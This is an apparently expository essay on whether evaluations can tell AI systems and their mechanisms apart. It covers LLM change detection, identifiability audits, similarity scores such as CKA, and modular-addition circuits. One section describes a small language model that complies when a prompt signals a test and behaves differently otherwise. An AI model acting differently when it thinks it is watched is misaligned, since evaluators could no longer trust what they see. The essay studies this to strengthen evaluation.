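More questions help only if the rival hypotheses predict different answers to them. The evidence in an answer is its probability under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. If every answer is equally probable under both hypotheses, this ratio is always 1, and no number of answers changes the odds. If an answer has a probability of 90% under one hypothesis and 10% under the other, seeing it once multiplies the odds by 9, and seeing it twice multiplies them by 81.

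Testing on random inputs can miss a difference between two systems. If they differ on one input in 10,000, a random sample of 1,000 has about a 90% chance of including no input on which they differ. It is better to search directly for inputs that produce different outputs. Researchers who compare neural networks as models of human vision call these controversial stimuli. For example, they might adjust the pixels of an image until one network is confident that it shows a 3 and another that it shows a 7. If most people shown the image see a 3, that counts against the second network as a model of human vision, even if both networks read ordinary digits perfectly.

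This method requires rivals that the evaluator can run, or that at least make definite predictions. The system under test may also behave like neither of them. For example, if people see no digit in the image, both networks are wrong.

Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, describe an example from robotics. A simple controller that moves a robot's legs in a fixed rhythm can compete with learned controllers on standard walking benchmarks. The simple controller doesn't use the robot's sensors, so an evaluator can distinguish it from the learned ones by adding noise to the sensor readings. The learned controllers then get much worse, while the simple one keeps working. Their behaviour now reveals a difference in what they depend on internally that the benchmark scores didn't show.

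Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, found that a language model's output is extremely sensitive to changes in the model on "border inputs", where two tokens are tied as the most likely first token of the answer. Suppose a small change in the weights raises one of the tied logits by 0.1. At temperature 1, that token's probability rises from 50% to 52.5%, which would take thousands of answers to notice. At temperature 0.01, it rises from 50% to 99.995%. On an ordinary input where one token's logit leads by 2, the same change has no visible effect at temperature 0.01, because the model already picks the leading token practically every time.

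Rounding makes exact ties common enough to find, although in theory they should almost never happen. Chauvin and colleagues found border inputs for 78% of 131 commercial services by sending very short prompts three times each and keeping those that got different answers. To check whether a model has changed, they request three answers to each of five border inputs. If the ties are exact, an unchanged model gives the same answer all three times for every input in only about one in 1,000 checks.

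In tests on open models, this method gave a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one about 90% of the time, for $2.20 for a year of hourly checks. The best competing text-only method reached 61% at the same cost and 88% at $67 a year. But border inputs show only that something has changed, which could be the model, its precision or its hidden instructions.

To find out which model is answering, the evaluator needs inputs that the candidates answer differently. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) describes LLMmap, a tool that uses eight specially written queries to tell 42 model versions apart with over 95% accuracy.

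If two deterministic networks give different outputs for the same input, they compute different functions. Proving that they agree on every input is much harder, even with all the weights. For ReLU networks this problem is co-NP-complete, as Wurm (2026) notes in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, so no known method is fast for all of them.

### An audit with 36 possible observations

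If evaluators can list the rival behaviours, they can check, before running any model, whether a planned test would separate them. *Beyond Local Accuracy* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) calls this a protocol-level identifiability audit. The audit applies the constancy rule to a finite list of candidates.

The example is a logic task in which the model uses given facts and rules to classify a statement as true, false or unknown. Each problem comes in three versions: the original, a version with an edit that changes the right answer, and a "sham" version with an edit that doesn't. The answers true, false and unknown can be assigned to the letters A, B and C in six ways. The evaluator can either let the model write a letter or compare the probabilities the model assigns to the three letters. This gives 3 × 6 × 2 = 36 possible observations per problem.

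Luo and colleagues wrote seven simple policies for this task. The ideal policy always answers correctly and changes its answer only when it should. The other six include one that sticks to its original answer, one that reacts to any edit, and one that works only with some assignments of letters. The evaluator must identify whether a policy is the ideal one.

| Observations | How many | Classes among the seven policies | Flawed policies that match the ideal one |
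| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original question only | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Adding the edit that changes the answer | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Adding the sham edit | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Adding the other way of reading answers | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Adding all six letter assignments | 36 | 7 | 0 |

The usual design asks only the original question and puts all seven policies in one class, while the full design separates them all. But the evaluator only has to separate the ideal policy from the six flawed ones. For each flawed policy, we can list the observations on which it differs from the ideal one, and a design works if it includes at least one observation from every list. Two observations are enough, and 26 pairs work. Each pair consists of a written answer to the version whose right answer changed and the letter probabilities for a sham version.

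The two observations are enough only for these seven policies. An eighth policy that behaved ideally on those two and wrongly on the other 34 would pass, so the audit's reliability depends on which rival policies it lists.

Luo and colleagues also tested two real language models with 7 and 8 billion weights. They measured how often the models answered the original question correctly and how often they showed "selective response", which means also answering the changed version correctly and keeping the same answer on the sham version. In a pilot with 24 problems, the models answered 40.3% of the original questions correctly. They responded selectively in only 13.8% of those cases, mostly because they failed to follow the edit that changed the answer. In a later check with 48 problems, balanced across all six possible changes of answer, accuracy was 62% and selective response was 32%.

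This gap comes partly from how the measure is defined. Selective response requires a correct answer to the original question, so it can't exceed accuracy. A model that got each of the two versions right 62% of the time, independently, and never changed its answer to the sham version would score only 38%. The comparison also can't show that the models respond to meaning alone, because the edits differ in form. One replaces a supporting fact, while the sham edit adds an irrelevant one.

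### Two models that write database queries

In that audit, the researchers knew how each policy worked because they had written it. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) instead used training to make a difference in mechanism likely. They trained two copies of a small language model to turn English requests into SQL, a language for querying databases. One copy saw the database's schema, which lists its tables and columns, with every training example, while the other never saw it.

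The requests use synonyms for the names in the database. For example, a request might mention a "url" when the column is called "website". A model that works as intended looks up the right name in the schema, while a model that has never seen a schema has to guess it from patterns in the training data. Habibi and colleagues tested both models with and without the schema:

| Schema in training | Schema in test | Whole query correct | Names correct |
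| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No | No | 72.1% | 93.5% |
| No | Yes | 10.4% | 83.6% |
| Yes | No | 0.0% | 40.4% |
| Yes | Yes | 94.0% | 99.1% |

When each model is tested as it was trained, the two models' accuracies on names are 93.5% and 99.1%, which looks like a small difference in skill.

Habibi and colleagues then compared mechanisms with 100 pairs of prompts that differed in one word of the schema. A pair passes if it meets three conditions. Changing the word must shift the model's preference between two answers by more than a set amount. Restoring the internal activity at that word in a single layer must undo at least 90% of the shift. The layer that works for the most pairs must also work for this one. The model trained with schemas passed on 76% of the pairs, and the other on 59%.

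The second model's failure shows up in its accuracy, though the paper calls it "invisible to accuracy metrics". In the paper's own table, when both models see the schema, one gets 94.0% of whole queries right and the other 10.4%, a much larger gap than the 17 points between their pass rates on the mechanism test. The low accuracy alone doesn't establish the mechanism, because the unfamiliar prompt format may have confused the second model. But the first of the three rules also needs only output probabilities, since it measures how the preferred answer shifts when a word in the schema changes.

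A model that never saw a schema in training still passes the mechanism test on 59% of the examples, so passing on one example is weak evidence that a model learned to use schemas. The paper also gives two values for the average difference between the models' shifts, 1.23 in the text and 0.93 in a table.

### When a model may recognise the test

*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) drops the earlier assumption that a system responds to an input in the same way whether or not it is being tested. It uses the term "normative indistinguishability" for the case where rival hypotheses about a model's alignment (how far it follows the intended norms) predict exactly the same observations during evaluation.

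Let θ be such a hypothesis. It determines a policy π_θ(a | h, z), the probability that the model takes action a after the interaction h, given a signal z. The signal can be anything the model observes that is correlated with being tested, such as the style of the prompts. The theorem makes three assumptions:

- The evaluator observes behaviour in only a finite set of interactions.
- The possible policies include some that depend on z.
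- At least two hypotheses agree on everything the evaluator observes but differ on some other interactions.

No behavioural test limited to those observations can tell the two hypotheses apart, because under both, the model takes each action with the same probability in every tested interaction, for every value of z that can occur in the test. The evaluator can conclude only that the model's policy belongs to a class of policies that comply during the test.

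Suppose an agent in a grid world has to reach a goal without stepping into lava, and all 1,000 test layouts have guardrails along the safe route. An agent that avoids lava everywhere can pass every test, but so can one that relies on the guardrails to find its way and one that takes a risky shortcut whenever there are few guardrails. Adding another thousand layouts with guardrails wouldn't tell these agents apart, but removing the guardrails from a few layouts could expose the two whose behavior depends on them.

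The theorem depends mostly on its third assumption, which presupposes two hypotheses that the test can't separate. The theorem doesn't establish how likely ordinary training is to produce such a model, and Santos-Grueiro says it is not a universal impossibility result. He also demonstrated that a small language model can comply when a prompt openly signals a test and behave differently when the signal is only implicit.

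A further result shows what an evaluator can do about this. Let V be the largest difference between the probabilities of any set of actions in testing and in real use, and let I be the information that the model's observations carry about which of the two situations it is in, measured with natural logarithms. If both situations are equally likely beforehand, then

V ≤ √(2I).

When tests look exactly like real use, I is zero and the model can't behave differently in the two. If the model's only clue is a signal that is right 55% of the time, I is about 0.005 and V is at most about 10 percentage points. A model that misbehaved whenever this signal pointed to real use would do so in 55% of real interactions, but also in 45% of tests, where the evaluator could see it.

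## Whether similarity scores can identify an architecture

An evaluator who can record a system's internal activity as well as its answers often compares the recordings with those from a network whose architecture is known, and summarizes the comparison as a similarity score. The evaluator may take a high score to mean that the two systems have the same architecture. Neuroscientists often reason this way about the brain, because they can record its neurons but don't know its architecture.

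A similarity score is a projection, because it reduces two large tables of activity to one number. By the constancy rule, an evaluator can infer a system's architecture from its score against a reference network only if every candidate with that score has the same architecture.

### Linear predictivity and CKA

Suppose we show the same inputs to two networks and record one layer in each. Let X be the table of activity in the first network, with one row per input and one column per unit, and let Y be the same kind of table for the second.

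Linear predictivity measures how well weighted sums of the first network's units reproduce the units of the second. For each unit of the second network, with activity y, the evaluator uses some of the inputs to find the weights b that minimise

‖y − Xb‖² + λ‖b‖²,

where ‖ ‖² again means the sum of the squared entries. The penalty λ keeps the weights small, so that they don't fit noise. The evaluator then computes the correlation between Xb and y on the remaining inputs, and takes the median over all units as the score.

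Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, compares the two networks' similarity matrices. After subtracting each unit's average activity, its linear version is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖).

If we write out each similarity matrix as a list of numbers, this is the cosine of the angle between the two lists. It runs from 0 to 1.

| Change to the first network | Linear predictivity | CKA |
| --- | --- | --- |
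| Reorder the units or rotate the layer | Same | Same |
| Multiply all activity by one number | Almost the same | Same |
| Apply any other invertible linear map | Almost the same | Usually changes |
| Add units with unrelated activity | Almost the same | Usually falls |
| Change how the output uses the units | Same | Same |

On the inputs (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), networks A and B have a CKA of 0.70. Adding (0, 0) as a fourth input raises it to 0.80, although neither network has changed. Linear predictivity can be perfect in both directions, because A's first unit equals B's first unit minus B's second. But it isn't always symmetrical. A's units predict the activity of a network whose only hidden unit computes x1 + x2, but that unit can't fully predict the activity of A's units.

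Since neither score depends on how the output uses the units, finding that out still takes an intervention.

### Directions that barely count

CKA depends mostly on the directions in which a layer's activity varies most. If the variances along the main directions are v₁, v₂ and so on, ‖XᵀX‖² is proportional to v₁² + v₂² + …, so a direction with a tenth of the variance counts a hundredth as much. Suppose a layer varies along two directions with variances 10 and 1. If we delete the smaller one, what remains still has a CKA of √(100/101), or about 0.995, with the original, even if the deleted direction carried the information that the task needs.

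Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity Through Statistical Testing*, showed that this happens in BERT, an early language model. They deleted the last layer's directions of variation one at a time, starting with the smallest. They had to delete 97% of the directions before the CKA difference between the original and reduced layers exceeded the difference between copies of BERT trained from different random starting weights. By then, the accuracy of a simple classifier that used the layer to predict a sentence's sentiment had fallen from 80% to 63%, and guessing would give 50%.

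Another score, projection-weighted canonical correlation analysis, was more sensitive and detected the damage at 55% of the directions, when accuracy had fallen only to 75%. But it was also too sensitive to differences that hardly matter. By this score, layer 7 of one BERT was less similar to layer 7 of a second BERT than to any other layer of the first BERT.

*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2025) compared 24 similarity scores in six tests, with 14 architectures and seven datasets. No score did best throughout. CKA ranked first for language models, eighth for vision models and 11th for networks that process graphs.

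One of these tests comes close to a question about mechanism. The researchers planted a clue to the right answer in the training data, and made the clue reliable for some groups of networks and unreliable for others. A good similarity score should rate networks from the same group as more alike than networks from different groups. In the paper's detailed examples, CKA separated the groups of image classifiers perfectly, reaching the maximum of 1.00. For BERT it reached only 0.38, and none of the other 23 similarity scores exceeded 0.64. Some of these failures may not reflect flaws in the scores, because nobody can fully control what a network learns from its training data, as Klabunde and colleagues point out.

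### Putting a known network in place of the brain

Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023), in *System Identification of Neural Systems*, tested whether similarity scores can identify an architecture. In this model-recovery test, they replaced the brain recordings with activity from an artificial network whose architecture they knew, and checked whether the usual scores could be used to pick that architecture from a list of candidates.

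They had reason to doubt the scores, because very different architectures did almost equally well when they used 15 trained networks to predict recordings from the visual cortex of macaques. The standard deviation of the scores was 0.021 in area V2, 0.023 in V4 and 0.016 in the inferotemporal cortex (IT), which is important for recognising objects. Some networks scored clearly higher than the rest only in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, and their designers had built known properties of V1 into them. The small spread in the other areas might mean that all these architectures are equally good models of the brain, or that the score can't be used to tell them apart.

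The recovery test used six image classifiers. AlexNet, VGG11 and ResNet18 are convolutional: they apply the same small filters across the image. CORnet-S is recurrent, ViT-B/32 is a transformer (the attention-based design behind most language models), and MLP-Mixer-B/16 alternates between mixing information across image patches and across features. Han and colleagues used each network in turn as the target. They showed the networks 3,200 images of synthetic objects and sampled 3,000 units from each target layer, because neuroscientists also record only some neurons.

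The candidates always included the correct architecture, trained on the same data from different random weights. For the Mixer, even the weights were the same. The recordings had no noise. If a method fails under these conditions, there is little reason to trust it on recordings from a brain.

With linear predictivity, the correct architecture scored highest for most layers, but a wrong one scored highest for several layers of VGG11, ResNet18 and CORnet-S. In one of these errors, the recurrent CORnet-S scored highest when the true architecture was ResNet18, which is purely feed-forward. An evaluator who relied on the score would have concluded that the system contained feedback loops. The confusion has some basis because a recurrent network that runs for several steps resembles a deep feed-forward network with the same weights in every layer, although this ResNet18 has different weights in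 each layer.

CKA gave the right architecture the highest score for every target in this test. Some wrong candidates scored nearly as high, even when the target was the Mixer and the right candidate had identical weights. The margin grew when the researchers recorded all of the target's units instead of 3,000.

The choice of images also mattered. To measure how clearly a score singles out the right architecture, Han and colleagues used the index

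(score of the right architecture − average score of the others) / (score of the right architecture + average score of the others).

Photographs and synthetic objects gave a higher index than textures and noise for all targets, including their early layers. This is awkward for neuroscience because a leading benchmark uses textures and noise to compare models of V1 and V2. But the set of textures and noise had only 135 images, while the other sets had at least 3,000, so the number of images may explain part of the difference.

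In practice, no list of candidates will contain the exact architecture of the brain. A more realistic aim is to identify a broad feature of the design, such as whether it uses convolution or attention. The researchers compared 12 convolutional networks and 14 transformers with three targets, leaving each target's own architecture off the list. In many of the target layers, the two groups' scores did not differ significantly:

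| Target | Type | Layers without a significant difference in CKA | In linear predictivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VGG13 | Convolutional | 1 | 3 |
| ResNet34 | Convolutional | 7 | 6 |
| ViT-L/16 | Transformer | 7 | 1 |

Scores varied so much within each group that an evaluator with only a few candidates could easily pick the wrong type.

AlexNet also predicted the monkeys' neurons about as well as it predicted another AlexNet. If the right architecture can't score higher than that against a copy of itself, a better model of the brain may not score much higher than AlexNet did. Han and colleagues suggest designing images to which particular architectures should respond differently. For example, a network in which every unit receives input from the whole image might show interactions between distant parts of the image that a network with only local connections would not.

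### Flexible fitting makes rivals look alike

Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, ran a recovery test with realistic noise. Their data came from an experiment in which people saw three photographs of objects and chose the odd one out. A vision model can do the same task using the similarity matrix S of its last layer. It chooses photograph a from a, b and c with probability

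exp(S_bc / T) / (exp(S_ab / T) + exp(S_ac / T) + exp(S_bc / T)),

where T is again a temperature. The more alike b and c are, the more often the model chooses a.

Models match people's choices better if the researcher first adjusts the last layer with a fitted linear map W, which changes the similarity matrix to XWWᵀXᵀ. With T = 1 and the inputs (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), network A picks (1, 0) as the odd one out 42% of the time and network B 67% of the time, so an evaluator can tell them apart by their choices. But W can undo the map between their hidden layers, so an evaluator who is allowed to fit W can make either network reproduce the other's choices exactly.

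Avitan and Golan fitted 20 vision models to 4.5 million human judgements, and set T so that the models' simulated answers were as variable as people's. Each model in turn then generated a set of simulated answers. For all 20 models, including the one that had generated the answers, they fitted a new W to part of this set and used it to predict answers about photographs not used in the fitting. Recovery succeeded if the generating model made the best predictions, which would happen 5% of the time by chance.

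| Artificial answers available for fitting | How often the generating model came first |
| --- | --- |
| A few thousand | Under 20% |
| 100,000 | Under 50% |
| 4.2 million | Under 80% |

With ten more candidates, recovery fell to about 70% even at 4.2 million answers. Identifying just the type of architecture, convolutional or transformer, was not much easier, as the best-fitting model had the right type in only 70.3% of cases.

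The number of adjustable weights doesn't explain the errors, because recovery was no better when all models had the same number. Part of the explanation is how much W had to change a model's similarity matrix to fit people's choices. When the change was large, other models often predicted that model's artificial answers better than it did. The same happened to models whose activity still varied along many directions after the fitting. The errors were also skewed toward one model, a version of OpenAI's CLIP, which repeatedly came first on answers that other models had generated.

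The experiment used 1,854 photographs. If a layer has at least that many units and its patterns for the photographs are linearly independent, a suitable W can turn its similarity matrix into any other similarity matrix for those photographs. Only the penalty on W and the test on new photographs prevent every such model from fitting perfectly.

The researchers repeated the test with less flexible versions of W, down to no fitting at all. Each increase in flexibility raised the models' accuracy on human judgements and lowered recovery. Anyone choosing a method by accuracy alone would pick the most flexible one. With that method, several models came close to the limit set by human variability, and none was significantly better than the rest. These percentages apply to one task and one set of models, and Avitan and Golan caution that they can't tell how severe the problem is for recordings of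 neurons.

### A simulated fish with a known circuit

Predicting how activity changes over time might seem a stricter test of mechanism than matching a similarity matrix. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski, 2026) tried this on a simulated zebrafish larva. The simulation includes the fish's body, the water, and a neural circuit that turns visual motion into swimming. Because the circuit is written in code, the researchers could compare any model of it with the actual circuit.

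The models had to predict the activity of 36 units over 256 time steps while the fish watched moving stripes. An AI system wrote candidate models as computer programs and kept revising those with the lowest errors. The researchers used three motion patterns for both this search and the ordinary test, and held back a fourth.

In a control experiment, the true circuit received the past activity but no visual input. It made worse predictions than a simple average of past activity, because without input the circuit settles to rest, whereas in the fish the moving stripes kept it active. An evaluator who ranked models by their errors on such data would reject the correct mechanism in favour of an average.

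With visual input, the best program from the search had an error almost ten times lower than standard forecasting methods on the ordinary test, but its error rose sharply on the fourth pattern of motion. The program had largely missed the connections from an early stage of visual processing to a later one. It relied instead on connections among the late-stage units, although the real circuit has no such connections, and so used a memory of recent activity in place of what the fish was seeing.

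The researchers then ran a second search with a wiring diagram, which listed the connections but not their strengths or whether they excite or inhibit. The best program from this search did much better on the fourth pattern. It recovered which connections excite and which inhibit, along with their relative strengths. Its error in the effective connections (how strongly each unit influences each other unit) was more than 30 times lower than the unconstrained program's.

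According to the constancy rule, the wiring diagram helped by ruling out candidates, as the engineer's knowledge of the pruning program did for networks A and B. Some of the improvement came directly from the diagram, which already showed that the late-stage units have no connections among themselves. Recovering the strengths and signs is more impressive, because the search had to derive them from the activity. Lueckmann and colleagues conclude that errors on familiar stimuli are a poor guide to mechanism, and recommend testing models of real brains on new kinds of stimuli. Real recordings will be harder to work with, because the simulation let the researchers observe every relevant unit and the sensory input without measurement noise.

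### Do large models converge on one representation?

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. It holds that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if the networks have different architectures and training data, or some process images and others text. If this is true, an evaluator can infer less about architecture from similar representations, because networks with different architectures will have them too.

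The empirical dispute is about the scores, but some critics also raise philosophical objections. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) accepts that models may come to share a statistical model of whatever generates their observations, but argues that this doesn't establish a single underlying reality. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) objects that the reality in question is a probability distribution, and that a representation couldn't converge to that kind of thing.

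Much of the evidence for the hypothesis comes from neighbour overlap. For each input, the evaluator lists the k inputs with the nearest representations in each model, then computes the share that the two lists have in common. The score is the average of this share over all inputs. When one model processes images and the other text, each input is a picture and its caption.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue that larger models can get higher scores without being more alike. One reason is width. Even if we shuffle the captions so that they no longer belong to the pictures, CKA isn't zero on average. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give the exact value as

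√(D₁D₂) / (n − 1),

where n is the number of inputs, and D₁ and D₂ measure how many directions the activity in each layer effectively varies along. With 1,024 inputs, two layers that vary along 50 directions each have a chance level of about 0.05, and two that vary along 500 have one of about 0.49. For neighbour overlap the chance level is k/(n − 1), or about 0.01 for k = 10, whatever the model.

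The other reason is depth. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two models with 12 layers each give 144 chances of a high score, and two with 40 layers each give 1,600.

To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the pairing of inputs many times and record the highest score over all pairs of layers each time. They take roughly the 95th percentile of these scores as a threshold τ, and convert an observed maximum s into

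(s − τ) / (1 − τ),

or zero if s is below τ. They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models, and measured how strongly each score was correlated with the language model's ability:

| Score | Before correction | After correction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour overlap | About 0.85 | About 0.85 |

Procrustes distance rotates one representation to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the remaining difference. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which inputs are close to each other, but not on the distances between them. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. They also say that the trend in CKA disappears, which is too strong a claim for a correlation of 0.45. They acknowledge, however, that a lack of evidence for global convergence doesn't disprove it.

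Researchers don't even agree on the trend in uncorrected scores. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) states that performance is linked to similarity only when similarity is measured by neighbour overlap, but the table shows an equally strong link for uncorrected CKA.

### Does the correction remove too much?

Shi and colleagues object that the correction can remove a real trend. The layers with the highest chance level largely determine the threshold, even if the models are most alike in other layers. Suppose a pair of small models has a highest CKA of 0.30 and a threshold of 0.10, which gives a corrected score of 0.20/0.90, or 0.22. A pair of large models has a highest CKA of 0.40, but one layer varies along so many directions that the threshold is 0.30. Their corrected score is 0.10/0.70, or 0.14, so the large models appear less alike than the small ones. If the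 layers that scored 0.40 had a chance level of 0.10, correcting those layers alone would have given 0.33.

For the LLaMA-1 family of language models, the correction changed the trend in CKA with model size from 0.68 to −0.85. Shi and colleagues predicted this drop from features of the individual models. When they fixed the layers in advance, at the middle or the end, and prepared the data as Huh and colleagues had, the trend kept its original direction after correction. They regard global convergence as an open question. That seems right, since their result removes an argument against convergence but doesn't prove it.

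The meaning of a neighbour-overlap score also changes with the number of inputs. Ten neighbours among 1,024 inputs are roughly the nearest 1%, but among a million they are the nearest 0.001%. In *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026), Koepke and colleagues found that the overlap between vision and language models collapses on large sets of inputs unless k, the number of neighbours compared, grows in proportion. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of this to the finer scale of the comparison. Two models may both place pictures of dogs near each other but differ in which of a thousand dogs they place closest to a given one.

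*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) distinguishes relations between inputs from the distances between them. According to Shi and colleagues, its evidence for shared global structure comes from minimum spanning trees, which connect all the inputs using the smallest total link length. But every such tree contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. In the models Shi and colleagues studied, these links made up about 88% of the links two trees shared, so comparing the trees mostly repeated the measurement of nearest-neighbour overlap (k = 1).

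Models can agree on neighbours and disagree on distances for a simple reason. Shi and colleagues analyse two training methods that both teach a network which inputs belong together. In their idealised setting, if one method produces a squared distance D between two inputs, the other produces

2(1 − e^(−D/2t)),

where t is a constant of the training method. With t = 0.5, the squared distances 0.2, 1 and 2 become 0.36, 1.26 and 1.73. The order is the same, so every input keeps its neighbours, but the largest distance is now about 5 times the smallest instead of 10 times. CKA stays below 1 however much data the two networks get, although both have learned the same relation between inputs. In experiments with trained networks that didn't meet the theory's assumptions, several of its predictions failed, so this remains one possible explanation of the pattern in large models.

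High similarity scores may also come from similar architectures. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights and found that untrained models with random weights were more alike than trained ones. It concludes that a substantial part of the convergence comes from the models' shared transformer design. That doesn't quite follow, because training changes the representations, and the similarity that remains afterwards could have another cause. But if untrained models can score higher than trained ones, a high score alone is no evidence that two models have learned the same thing.

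## What counts as the same mechanism

Quicksort sorts a list by picking one item, splitting the rest into smaller and larger items, and sorting each part the same way. Suppose one program always picks the first item and another picks at random. They use the same mechanism if we describe both only as "quicksort", but different mechanisms if we also describe how they pick the item.

The claim that two networks work differently is also neither true nor false until someone chooses a level of description, meaning a list of the quantities and steps that count as part of the mechanism. An evaluator who can record every unit and read every weight still has to make that choice.

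### The clock and the pizza

Researchers have disagreed about the right level even for a task as simple as modular addition, which means adding two numbers a and b and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number p. On a clock, p is 12, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on this task with p = 59. They found two main algorithms among networks that all gave the right answers.

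Both algorithms start by placing the numbers on a circle, like the hours on a clock face. With p = 12, the number 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. The clock algorithm, which Neel Nanda and colleagues had found earlier, adds the angles. The total is 390°, which is the same direction as 30°, or 1 o'clock. To add angles, the network has to multiply coordinates, which it can do with its attention mechanism.

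The pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between the two points instead. For 10 and 3, the midpoint lies in the direction of 15°, and doubling this angle gives 30°, again 1 o'clock. For 6 and 7, which also add up to 1, the midpoint is on the opposite side of the centre, at 195°, and doubling gives 390°. No multiplication is necessary, because

|cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t,

and ReLU units can easily compute absolute values.

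The two algorithms give each candidate answer c a different logit:

- clock: cos(w(a + b − c))
- pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

Here w converts numbers into angles. For the right answer, the cosine that contains c is 1, so the clock's logit is 1 for every pair, while the pizza's equals the midpoint's distance from the centre. That distance is 0.97 for 12 and 1 but 0.26 for 10 and 3. For opposite numbers such as 1 and 7 it is zero, so the pizza algorithm can't determine the answer. With p = 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite. The networks also use several circles with the numbers in different orders, so a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle can be close together on another.

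This gave Zhong and colleagues a way to tell the networks apart. They measured how much the logit of the right answer varies among pairs with the same difference a − b, relative to its variation over all pairs. The ratio was 0.85 for a typical clock network and 0.17 for a typical pizza network. An evaluator can therefore distinguish the two without looking inside them, but only by seeing the logits as well as the answers. A second measure compares how the output responds to small changes in each of the two inputs' positions. The pizza network takes a midpoint, which treats both inputs alike, so its two responses should match. The similarity between the responses was 99% in the pizza network and 33% in the clock network.

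The algorithm a network learned depended mainly on its attention. When Zhong and colleagues gradually replaced attention with a fixed average, networks switched from the clock algorithm to the pizza algorithm, and some appeared to combine the two. Only 34% of the one-layer networks that solved the task arranged the numbers in circles. Others used lines or more complicated curves, which the researchers left for later work.

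Zhong and colleagues define "Pizza" fairly abstractly, by the pattern in the logits rather than by a particular circuit. The circuit they found in a real network was more complicated than the formula above.

### One algorithm after all?

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that clock and pizza are two versions of one algorithm. The argument starts from the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets us split one modular sum into smaller ones. For example, since 91 = 7 × 13, we can add two numbers modulo 91 by adding them modulo 7 and modulo 13 separately. If the remainders are 3 and 10, the answer must be 10, because no other number from 0 to 90 leaves both remainders.

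This can't work exactly for 59, which is prime. McCracken and colleagues propose that networks do something similar with groups of numbers that lie close together on a circle. Each unit is active when the answer is in its group. Each circle narrows down the answer, and several together leave only one candidate.

They prove that a few circles are enough. If the network picks m circles at random, the right answer beats every other by more than a share δ of its own score, with probability at least ρ, as long as

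m > (2 ln p − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1).

For a 10% lead with 95% probability, this means six circles for p = 59 and nine for p = 5,900. The number of circles in trained clock and pizza networks also grew roughly with the logarithm of p. With p = 66, which has factors, networks tended to use circles that match those factors, as the theory suggests.

*On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) proposes another unification, in which the networks all approximate the same map from pairs of angles to their sum and differ only in their intermediate representations. That map is just modular addition written with angles, so apart from the use of circles, networks that share it have little more in common than their answers. The intermediate representations are exactly where clock and pizza differ.

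Neither side has to be wrong, because they describe the networks at different levels:

| What the description includes | Are clock and pizza the same? |
| --- | --- |
| The answers | Yes |
| Narrowing down the answer on several circles | Yes |
| How the network combines two points on a circle | No |
| The logits | No |
| The weights | No, and two separately trained clock networks would differ too |

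McCracken and colleagues compare this to a standard method for searching a network of connected points. Programmers can implement that method with different data structures. The comparison is fair, but it doesn't show that differences between implementations never matter.

### Swapping values in the algorithm and the network

Causal abstraction tests whether an algorithm describes a network at a chosen level by checking whether matching interventions on the two have matching effects. The evaluator first needs an alignment map, which defines how the network's activity encodes each variable of the algorithm. They then run the network on one input, replace the value of one variable with its value for a second input, and make the same replacement in the algorithm. The interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of these swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output.

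We can do this by hand for networks A and B, which both compute x1 + x2. Consider two algorithms:

- Late addition stores x1 and x2 separately and adds them at the end.
- Early addition computes the sum first and then copies it to the output.

If the first input is (3, 5) and the second is (10, 1), replacing the stored x2 with 1 in late addition changes the output to 3 + 1 = 4. Setting the second hidden unit to 1 also gives 4 in network A but leaves the output at 8 in network B, so late addition seems to describe A but not B.

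That assumes that each variable corresponds to a single unit. B's first unit minus its second also equals x1. If we keep this difference at 3 and set the second unit to 1, the first unit becomes 4, and B's output is also 4. A similar argument shows that early addition fits A. If we replace the sum with 11 and leave the second unit at 5, A's first unit becomes 6, and the output is 11.

If variables must be single units, each algorithm describes only one of the networks. If the alignment map can be any invertible linear map, both algorithms describe both networks, and whether a network adds early or late has no definite answer. If the map must be a rotation, A fits both algorithms, but B fits only early addition, because the directions that encode x1 and x2 in B are not at right angles.

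### Any algorithm in any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map can also be nonlinear, then under fairly weak assumptions it can perfectly match any network to any algorithm that gives the same answers. One assumption is that different inputs always produce different activity in each layer. Another is that every possible output results from some pattern of activity in each layer.

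Under these assumptions, the map can recover the input from the network's activity and compute the algorithm's variables itself. After a swap, it can set the activity to a pattern that makes the network produce the required output. The test succeeds even if the network never computed those variables.

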